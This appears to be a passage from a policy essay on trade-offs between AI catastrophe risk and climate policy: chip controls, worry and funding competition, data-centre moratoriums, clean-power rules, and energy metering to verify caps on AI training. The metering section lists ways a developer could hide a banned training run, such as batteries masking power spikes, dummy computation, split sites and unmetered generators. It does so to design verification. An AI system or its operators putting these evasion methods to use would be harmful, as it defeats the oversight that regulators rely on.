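Cooperation on AI has also survived new chip controls. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The rule on foreign data centres followed on 16 November, and days later the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as the US treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

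These cases are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem. Leaders like to have something to announce at a summit, and vague promises are easy to make. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would keep humans involved. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no second round before Biden left office. Nobody can observe how much further the governments would have gone without the tariffs and chip controls, but the cases do count against the idea that such measures usually end talks on the other risk.

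### Restrictions or rivalry?

Rivalry could explain both the restrictions and the poor cooperation, but the evidence on minerals suggests that the restrictions are partly responsible. China acted within days of several US rules, and a rivalry that had lasted for years does not easily explain that timing. The truce of November 2025 is better evidence, because the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025) and China suspended its October package for the same period.

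Chip controls can trigger Chinese retaliation, but how far China goes seems to depend on what else it and the other government want from each other at the time. China suspended its ban on gallium and germanium even though the chip controls that had preceded the ban remained in place. It extended that suspension on 24 November 2026, eight days after the new US rule on data centres. China also reportedly withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, long before any AI controls existed.

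Rivalry and domestic politics explain more of the trouble in diplomacy. Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement because he opposed it, and would have done so without any dispute over chips. He also rejected global regulation of AI in November 2026 while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Lower American tariffs on Chinese cars would not have changed Trump's mind.

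The largest side effects could still come through diplomacy. Suppose better relations between the United States and China would cut world CO2 emissions by 1% for ten years, and chip controls caused a tenth of the failure to achieve this. The controls would then add about 430 million tonnes of CO2, nine times as much as in the battery example. This would cause 0.0002 °C of warming and about $80 billion of damage at $190 a tonne. Under the assumptions used earlier for gas plants, the chance of a climate catastrophe would rise by about 0.00014 percentage points. Chip controls that lower AI risk by any noticeable amount would pass the break-even test, so the case for them depends on whether they do lower it.

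A carbon border charge is harder to judge. Suppose it avoids 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years, which lowers the chance of a climate catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points. Suppose also that a treaty between the United States and China would cut AI risk from 10% to 9.5%. The charge then fails the break-even test if it lowers the chance of such a treaty by more than about 0.06 percentage points. No diplomat could detect a change that small, so the test can't settle whether to adopt the charge. The $190 billion of ordinary climate damage that the charge would prevent is a much firmer reason to adopt it.

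Tariffs on clean products do not pose this dilemma, at least if they have little effect on domestic support for climate policy, because they both slow emission cuts and add to the friction with China. A government concerned only with these two risks would then have no reason to keep them. A government that also worries about depending on Chinese supplies could instead fund stockpiles and new magnet factories, which would protect it from an export ban without raising the price of imported electric cars.

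## Competition for public attention and money

People who work on one risk sometimes complain that the other gets too much attention. If public concern, political time and money are limited, a successful campaign about either AI catastrophe or climate change could weaken policy on the other, even if the campaign had no effect on power plants, chips or treaties.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that they worry less about other threats when they become more worried about one. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry". The rival hypothesis is that worry spreads. Someone who has lived through one disaster may stop assuming that the world is safe, and then take other dangers more seriously.

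Some early evidence supported Weber. In Britain and the United States, concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, a review of earlier tests, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) report that farmers in Argentina who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics. But a recession also changes what people think they can afford, so the fall in concern may have had little to do with a limit on worry.

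The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues) surveyed the same Britons before and during the pandemic. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) did the same in Norway. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared surveys with tweets and news in the United States, Italy and China.

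| Study | Sample | Worry about climate change | Attention to climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | 1,858 people, April 2019 and June 2020 | No change on three of four measures of seriousness; a fall of 0.10 on a five-point scale on the other | Share of British tweets containing "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064% |
| Gregersen and colleagues | 7,998 people, January 2020 and January 2021 | Small fall, except among people born since 1980 | Not measured |
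| Sisco and colleagues | Surveys, tweets and news in three countries | No fall as worry about COVID-19 rose | Fell |

The one fall in Britain had an effect size of 0.09, so the average answer moved by less than a tenth of the usual spread between people. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose slightly. Three months into a strict lockdown, 55% of the British sample called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

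Worry about the climate fell about as little in Norway, and fear of infection does not seem to explain the fall. People who worried more about catching the virus were no more likely to have lost their worry about the climate. However, Norwegians were not very afraid of infection, so there was less new worry to displace their worry about the climate.

Sisco and colleagues conclude that attention is limited but worry probably is not. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* treats a drop in climate tweets as support for Weber's hypothesis, but people can post less about a danger and still fear it just as much.

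*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) is harder to dismiss because it examines the emotions expressed in tweets. In nearly 24 million tweets about climate change, words of fear and anxiety became rarer when COVID-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Word counts measure feelings only roughly, and the people who kept tweeting about the climate during a pandemic may have been unusual, so the panels that followed the same individuals are stronger evidence.

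Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. About 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the most affected group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry. This fits the idea that worry spreads from one threat to another better than the idea that war uses up people's capacity for worry, but nobody surveyed the same people before the war. Some of the link may also come from respondents who tend to choose the top of any scale.

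A new threat can sometimes reduce support for climate policies without making people less worried about climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a European experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for these policies, compared with a message about climate alone. An experiment in Germany found no such drop from the war in Ukraine.

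### Stories about AI catastrophe

A pandemic is only a stand-in for AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most relevant experiments, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested a common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

Three online experiments in 2024 had a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe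 rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the headlines reduce concern about climate change. Bias and extinction are both reasons to distrust AI, so a story about one may easily raise concern about the other. Climate change has no such connection, so the result may not apply to it. They also recorded the importance of other societal issues, but the article's main text gives no result for it. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news. A similar experiment that ended with questions about carbon taxes and clean power would be cheap and would address the gap directly.

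Polls can't replace that experiment, but they show no obvious sign that concern about AI is crowding out concern about climate change. In March 2026, 44% of American adults worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record of 46%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*. Knight (2026), in *Pew survey*, reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup suspects that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy has kept worry about climate change high, which could hide a small decrease caused by concern about AI.

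AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in one survey of American voters, but it had risen faster than any other and overtaken climate change, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. But issues in a ranking always compete for places, so when AI moves past climate change, climate change drops a place even if nobody cares less about climate change.

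News coverage of climate change fell by 14% in 2025, to 38% below its 2021 peak, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming*. Coverage peaked before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't have started the decline. Grist reports that experts are unsure of the cause and mentions the passage of the US climate law in 2022, which may have made the problem feel less urgent.

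Stories of AI catastrophe may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. Campaigners who act on this finding will talk less about extinction, and their message will compete with worries about wages and schools at least as much as with climate change.

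Some people give climate change priority over AI risk. When Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction, 58% mentioned climate change and 9% AI. An American survey found that 26% of people rejected the statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. People who gave this reason make up about 9% of the public. Their answers show that some people see the two causes as rivals, but not that they would have supported AI policy if climate change did not exist.

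Worries about AI and the climate can also overlap. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

### Money and staff

Public worry does not determine what institutions do. American worry about climate change is near a record high, yet the government has repealed most of the country's main climate law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

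Some critics are confident that concern about AI risk has drawn money away from other problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a story in which the danger from superintelligence dwarfs every other problem, and asserts that the story has visibly affected how resources are allocated. A climate donor who believed it would have a reason to switch to AI safety. But growth in AI safety funding does not show that the money came from climate work.

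Climate giving has grown quickly. Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that foundations gave $6 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, 30% more than in 2023 and over twice as much as in 2020. They also cite early signs that giving held steady or rose in 2025. Including gifts from individuals, the 2024 total was between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of the world's philanthropy, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026).

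AI safety receives far less money than climate work, and its total is uncertain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that its numbers are often best guesses. One funder it covers, Longview, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round came to about $34 million, of which about $29 million (86%) went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. If AI safety attracted $1 billion a year, a generous assumption, and all of it went to the climate instead, climate giving would be only 5% to 9% larger.

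These proportions could soon change. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the $2 trillion valuation investors had in mind, the company's pledge alone would be worth about $100 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would give away $5 billion annually, nearly as much as foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024.

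*From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety and global health. Climate groups may therefore get little of the money these people donate. But this wealth is new, so climate groups that receive none of it are no poorer than before.

No public budget decision is known to have moved money from climate to AI safety. Good evidence of such a shift would be an explicit trade-off like the one the British government announced in February 2025, when it said it would cut foreign aid, which includes climate aid, to pay for defence. When the US Congress ended many clean-energy tax credits in 2025, the savings helped to pay for tax cuts. Britain started its AI safety taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, less than 1% of the £11.6 billion it had promised poorer countries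 for climate work over five years.

There is less evidence on competition for staff. About 35 million people had clean-energy jobs in 2023, while probably no more than a few thousand work full-time on AI safety, so AI safety can't be taking a large share of the climate workforce. Competition is more plausible for a small group of policy experts and graduates who choose a career by the size of the problem they would work on. The careers charity 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on advanced AI. However, it had never treated climate change as a top priority, so the change probably drew few recruits away from climate work.

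A larger budget can make up for lost donations, but the time governments have to deal with problems is harder to increase. Ord guesses that climate change adds to existential risk by straining governments. His guess depends on limits like this one, and surveys of public worry are not evidence for or against it.

### Waiting for a promised technology

A promised technology can weaken climate policy even if concern and budgets stay the same. If a government expects a cheap solution in fifteen years, expensive cuts today look wasteful, so it sets a weaker target or postpones a rule. Companies then build gas plants and factories they would otherwise have avoided. If the technology arrives late or fails, nobody can make the missed cuts retroactively. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence and have studied it mostly for solar geoengineering.

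Experiments on whether learning about geoengineering makes people less willing to cut emissions give mixed results. In a German study published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their more than 650 participants about stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering. Those participants put more money into carbon offsets than the others did. In a 2019 American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing it as a partial solution had a smaller effect. Wiener and colleagues note that many studies find no reduction in willingness to cut emissions, or even an increase.

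Critics reply that such studies examine the wrong people. A member of the public gains little from a delay, but an oil company or a finance ministry can save billions and may welcome a respectable reason to wait. In Britain, for example, large new fossil-fuel power stations had to leave room from 2009 for equipment to capture their CO2. Companies opened gas plants under this rule, and by 2025 none was capturing its emissions at scale. The promise of later capture may have made the plants easier to approve, but Britain also needed the electricity and might have approved them anyway. The critics are right that the experiments are limited, but it is just as hard to prove that companies and governments use such promises to justify delay.

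Neither side's evidence applies neatly to AI. Aerosol injection alarms many people, which may be why some of them become more eager to cut emissions. The idea that AI will invent cheap clean power is much more pleasant, and resembles the "major solution" in Raimi's experiment, which did reduce support for cutting emissions.

### AI promises and missed climate targets

Technology leaders have publicly promised that AI will help solve climate change. In a 2024 essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI listed fixing the climate among the triumphs that AI would eventually make commonplace. That October, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went further, saying that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. His argument is a clear example of mitigation deterrence, because it offers a future benefit as a reason to accept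 more emissions now. Deterrence does its harm in the years before anyone knows whether AI can deliver the promised cuts.

Meanwhile, the companies have moved further from their own climate targets. In 2020 Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but by 2023 its emissions had risen by 29%. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that AI had made the goal about five times as far away. Google aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, but in a 2024 report it said its emissions had grown by 48% since 2019. In the same report, Google repeated the estimate it had made with BCG of how much AI could reduce emissions.

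The companies missed their targets mostly because their businesses grew, and the failures do not show that faith in AI was the cause. Microsoft's emissions rose mainly because of the steel, concrete and chips made for new data centres, and a company that expanded as fast for any other reason would have had the same trouble. The largest technology companies also kept buying clean power, which they would hardly have done if they had decided to leave the climate to a future AI. The promise of future cuts may still have made it easier for executives to tell investors and the public that the targets would have to wait.

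Google's increase of about 4.6 million tonnes a year is tiny in any case. The world emits that much in about an hour. Deterrence would matter far more if governments began to reason as Schmidt does. Suppose that hope in AI kept world emissions 1% higher than they would otherwise be for ten years:

0.01 × 43.3 billion tonnes × 10 = 4.3 billion tonnes

These emissions would exceed the 3.3 billion tonnes in the high case for staying ahead in AI. They would cause about 0.002 °C of warming and, at $190 a tonne, about $820 billion of damage. Under the assumptions used for gas plants, they would raise the chance of a climate catastrophe by about 0.0014 percentage points. The 1% is invented, and no study has measured the true figure.

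Companies promote AI's climate benefits mainly to sell AI and defend its growth, so most of this harm would not be a side effect of a measure against AI risk. It becomes one when supporters of staying ahead use those benefits to argue for building AI faster. They could avoid it by arguing from safety alone. Governments can also protect themselves by not counting emissions cuts from AI toward near-term targets until someone has measured them.

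## Policies that could lower both risks

Governments would face fewer of these conflicts if they could find risk-superior measures, meaning policies that lower both AI risk and climate risk. Most candidates concern data centres, which developers need to build frontier AI. Many data centres run on fossil fuels, so a single rule might slow dangerous work and cut emissions.

### Data-centre moratoriums

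A data-centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building or approving large data centres. In December 2025, more than 230 groups asked the US Congress for a national one, citing electricity bills and the environment (Brady, 2025, *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction*). By June 2026, more than 520 groups had signed a similar letter (Food & Water Watch, 2026, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*). Legislators and voters soon took up the idea.

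| Where | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts (MW) or more until November 2027 | Passed 79–62 and 21–13 in April 2026; the governor vetoed it |
| New York legislature | One-year pause in permits for data centres above 20 MW | Passed 44–16 and 102–39 in June 2026; the governor has until the end of the year to decide |
| New York governor | Pause in state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | In force since 14 July 2026 |
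| US Congress | National ban on building or upgrading AI data centres | Announced in March 2026; unlikely to pass |
| Local ballots | At least 50 measures in 13 states | 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November 2026 favoured tighter controls |

Maine would have been the first US state with a moratorium on large data centers (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*, 2026). Governor Mills vetoed the bill but wrote that she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay (Mills, 2026). The House voted 72–65 to override her veto, short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, 2026).

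New York instead became the first state with a data center moratorium. The legislature passed a stricter bill (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026), and about six weeks later Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own pause. It has no fixed end date and lasts until a state department finishes an environmental review (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ expects Hochul to veto the stricter bill (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). In early December, the bill's supporters were still urging her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

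*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most US states also had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the ballot results and lists cities that tightened their rules after the November elections. In Europe, local groups planned protests that month to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres, according to *Data centres and AI at COP31* (Beyond Fossil Fuels, 2026).

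### Would a moratorium slow AI?

A state or city moratorium on data centres probably does almost nothing to reduce AI risk. Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but disputes many environmental claims about data centres, points out that a developer turned away by one county can usually find another that wants the project. Frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knew of no ban that had affected any of them.

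Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on building data centres in one state delays AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody builds them elsewhere. This may be too low. By the method used earlier for clean power, preventing half a gigawatt of AI data centres from opening anywhere would delay the growth of computing by about nine days. But blocked projects often move, so the real delay could be shorter than either figure.

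The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would go much further by halting even half-finished projects until Congress passed laws to protect people from AI. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. It is separate from the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September.

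If the bill delayed dangerous systems by six months and safety researchers used the time well, AI risk would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, based on Ord's and McAleese's figures. Delaying the 15.8 GW of off-grid gas power now under construction by a year would avoid up to 47 million tonnes of emissions, or about 0.00002 °C of warming. In that case, the bill would lower both risks, though its effect on the climate would be tiny.

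Companies could undo much of the AI safety benefit of limits on new data centres by moving chips from customers to research. Masley expects such limits to make AI slower and more expensive for the public but leave training mostly unaffected. Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing would help prevent companies from moving chips in this way.

The ban on upgrades could also backfire. The bill does not define an upgrade, and it counts equipment as part of a data centre. If officials interpret the ban broadly, it would prevent owners from replacing old chips with more efficient ones, or gas generators with batteries.

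### Supporters and opponents

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls Sanders one of the few politicians to base a data-centre moratorium on AI safety. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed the letter of June 2026, and unions of professors and nurses back the bill, according to the AAUP, the professors' association.

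People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to join the opponents of data centres. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, does not endorse a moratorium as good policy but accepts parts of one as a way to strengthen the political bloc against AI. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues for using political capital to teach legislators about dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons instead. Masley fears that voters will regard a moratorium as the toughest possible position on AI and lose interest in rules for the models themselves. He also cites a poll in which very few opponents of data centres gave reasons related to AI safety.

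The alliance therefore depends mostly on a shared target. Developers could split it by offering clean power and lower electricity bills, which would meet the main demands of many environmental groups without reducing the risk of AI catastrophe.

A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium could lead to rationing of digital services and weaken American competitiveness. Rationing is plausible because chips and power are already scarce. The loss of competitiveness matters for AI risk only if an American lead makes AI safer.

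In New York, a technology group representing Meta and Google warned that a 12-month data center moratorium would push investment elsewhere, and a plumbers' union said it would destroy jobs (WAMC, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). The warning about investment is the industry's best argument, because if projects move to another state, the first state loses the jobs and no one is safer.

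### When computing moves

Suppose a moratorium blocks a data centre that would have drawn 114 MW, or one terawatt-hour a year, from a grid that emits 0.3 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The company instead builds the same data centre where the grid emits 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

emissions without the moratorium = 1,000,000 MWh × 0.3 = 300,000 tonnes a year

emissions after the move = 1,000,000 MWh × 0.6 = 600,000 tonnes a year

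The moratorium has added 300,000 tonnes a year, which would cause about $57 million of damage at $190 a tonne. If only part of the computing moves, the result is

change in emissions = 600,000 × share that moves − 300,000

If a fifth of the computing moves, emissions fall by 180,000 tonnes. If half of it moves, the moratorium leaves emissions unchanged, because the new grid is twice as dirty as the old one. If the two grids were swapped, emissions would fall even if all the computing moved, unless the company did more computing at the new site.

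Leakage is a serious possibility in New York, which gets much of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants. Data centres that would need nearly 12 GW were waiting to connect to its grid in May 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). A developer who gave up on New York and built an off-grid gas plant in another state could easily emit more than twice as much as they would have using New York's grid.

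Oversight of AI can weaken in the same way. Moving a data center to another state changes little, because federal law and any rules that bind the developer still apply. If the data center moves abroad, American courts can still demand records from an American company, but inspectors need the host country's permission to enter the site. The host could also seize the chips or copy the models. If a foreign developer gets the computing power instead, American safety rules may not cover that developer at all.

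Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors miss 20% of dangerous training projects at home and 50% abroad. A moratorium at home then reduces the number of missed projects only if fewer than 40% of all dangerous projects move abroad. The American rule of November 2026, which makes foreign data centres identify their users, should narrow the gap between the two rates, though inspectors cannot tell from a list of users what those users are training.

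The export ban in Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill is meant to prevent leakage abroad. But it exempts only countries with comparable laws on everything from AI approval to union jobs, and few if any have them. The ban would therefore cut off allies as well as China, and some allies might retaliate or buy Chinese chips instead. Allies would more easily accept a narrower condition, such as independent safety tests and access for inspectors.

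### The COP31 pledge

Another approach is to let data centres grow but require cleaner power. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Türkiye, the hosts launched a voluntary version of this approach, the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, on 16 November 2026. It covers clean power and efficient buildings, responsible design and recycling, measurement of AI's environmental effects, and support for AI that helps with climate work.

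The main text calls for a larger share of clean power but sets no figure or deadline, and states that its objectives "create no new obligations". Governments can choose optional commitments in an annex, including one to gradually require AI operators to use low-emission energy. Signatories are to review progress at each climate summit until 2030, but face no penalty for doing nothing.

The COP31 AI pledge started with 90 endorsements, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Only nine came from countries, all of them small except South Korea. Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but announced its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The World Resources Institute wants the pledge to lead to accountability (*Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate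 Ambition into Accountability*, 2026).

Even perfect compliance with the pledge would do little to reduce AI risk, because the pledge does not limit computing and calls for more computing capacity in developing countries.

### Binding rules on power

A binding rule that data centres use clean power works only if the clean supply is new. If a data centre buys the output of an old hydroelectric dam, the dam's former customers may have to use gas instead. The new supply should also serve the same grid at the same hours, since a solar farm can't run a data centre at night without storage.

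In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must match at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. Because the match is yearly, data centres can still use gas power on calm nights. The regulator also requires new data centres to provide generators or batteries that can cover their demand, and some developers will choose gas generators.

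Such rules hardly slow AI, because electricity is such a small part of its cost that most developers would pay extra for clean power. A stricter rule could bar a data centre from opening until its clean power supply was running. If the building took two years and the power plant three, the rule would delay the computing by a year. The delay would lower AI risk a little, but the rule would also give developers the same reason to leave as a moratorium does.

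Connecting a data centre to the grid instead of running it on off-grid gas saves about 300,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per terawatt-hour, as much as the leakage example adds. Developers generally want this because grid power is cheaper, but households may object if they have to pay for the new lines. A grid connection could slightly increase AI risk if it comes faster, since the chips could then start work sooner.

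The conflict is sharper for data centres that reduce their demand at peak times. Utilities build enough power stations and lines for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its use in those hours can connect without new plants. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, equal to about 22 hours at full power. A Texas law passed that year requires large new users to be ready to cut their demand in grid emergencies.

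Flexible demand could avoid a lot of off-grid gas generation, provided that data center owners don't switch to diesel generators at peak times. But 76 GW is two and a half times what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. If power became the main limit on AI again, flexible demand could speed up AI more than almost any other climate measure.

Developers badly want early grid connections, so a government could remove this conflict by offering them only to companies that use new clean power, reduce demand at peak times, accept independent audits of their models, and keep research computing under an agreed cap. The first two conditions would cut emissions and the others would lower AI risk. Developers could avoid these conditions by building off-grid, so the same conditions would have to apply there.

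### What an electricity meter can show

Any cap on AI training needs a way to catch cheats, and electricity is hard to hide. At about 2,500 watts per chip, cooling included, one megawatt-hour runs 400 chips for an hour. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, which is roughly right for the chips of 2025, then

1 MWh = 400 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 calculations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^27 calculations. A run of that size would need about 700,000 MWh. If a data centre's electricity meter showed that it had used 200,000 MWh in three months, it could not have completed such a run in that time. A reading of 2 million MWh would not prove that a data centre had broken the ban, because it might have used the electricity to answer customers' questions.

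Inspectors would have to update the conversion as chips improve. If new chips did four times as many calculations per megawatt-hour, a banned run would need only 175,000 MWh, and inspectors could no longer rule out the smaller site.

More frequent readings of power use could help distinguish training from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips start and pause together, so power use jumps up and down within seconds, while customers' requests rise and fall more smoothly over the day. But a company could hide the jumps with batteries or by running useless calculations during the pauses, and an honest company might install the same batteries to help the grid. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and grading the results, which can look much like serving customers.

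A cheat could instead split a run between several sites or power it with gas generators that utilities don't meter. Satellite pictures can expose the generators, as they did in New Jersey. Inspectors could also wrongly suspect a university that was running a large physics simulation.

Meters are most useful for checking a company's own records. If the logs proposed by Larsen and Dean accounted for 1.2 million MWh and the meter showed 2 million, an auditor would know that 40% of the electricity was unexplained and could demand an inspection. Quarterly totals would be enough for this. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would have the energy secretary publish such totals for every AI data centre, along with its emissions, and would let the secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

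The same figures would help climate regulators, who could use measurements instead of modelled estimates like the Harvard team's. A clean-power rule is hard to enforce without such reports, though reports alone do not cut emissions. The European Union already requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use once a year. Companies may object that detailed readings would reveal their plans to rivals, so a regulator could publish the totals and share the detailed readings only with inspectors.

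### Who could weigh both risks

Today, mostly separate bodies deal with AI and climate. In work on solar geoengineering, Wiener and colleagues compare such an uncoordinated arrangement with a coordinated one and with a single regulator. Much of their comparison also applies to AI and climate.

Separate bodies know their own subjects well, and governments can learn from one another's different policies. But separate bodies also leave gaps between their subjects. New York's review of data centres, for example, covers the grid, water, air quality and local communities, so an official who follows that list has no reason to ask whether AI oversight will suffer if the computing moves abroad.

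A single regulator could consider both risks together. But governments would need years to create one, it would concentrate a lot of power, and its mistakes would affect both risks. An international regulator is especially unlikely. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against the kind of climate treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol.

In a coordinated arrangement, the existing bodies keep their powers but share information and settle conflicts between their policies. American agencies have handled biotechnology this way for four decades. Requiring two agencies to approve each measure blocks more bad measures, but also more good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency rejects a fifth of good measures and approves a fifth of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 4% of bad measures pass and 36% of good ones fail. Double approval therefore suits steps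 that are hard to reverse, such as solar geoengineering. For routine decisions such as grid connections, one agency could decide after publicly answering the other's objections.

Wiener suggests several bodies that could coordinate a national government's work. The White House already has an office that reviews major regulations and can make agencies consider side effects, but it answers to a president who may want more AI and more coal. An independent "council of risk analysts", which Graham and Wiener proposed in 1995, could give franker advice but would have no power to enforce it. The government could combine the two by requiring the office to reply publicly to the council's findings.

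No international body has clear authority over both risks. Wiener and colleagues recommend starting with regular international assessments and a shared monitoring system, which a few important countries could set up without waiting for the rest. For AI and climate, the IPCC could write a joint assessment with the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the monitoring system could include electricity reports.
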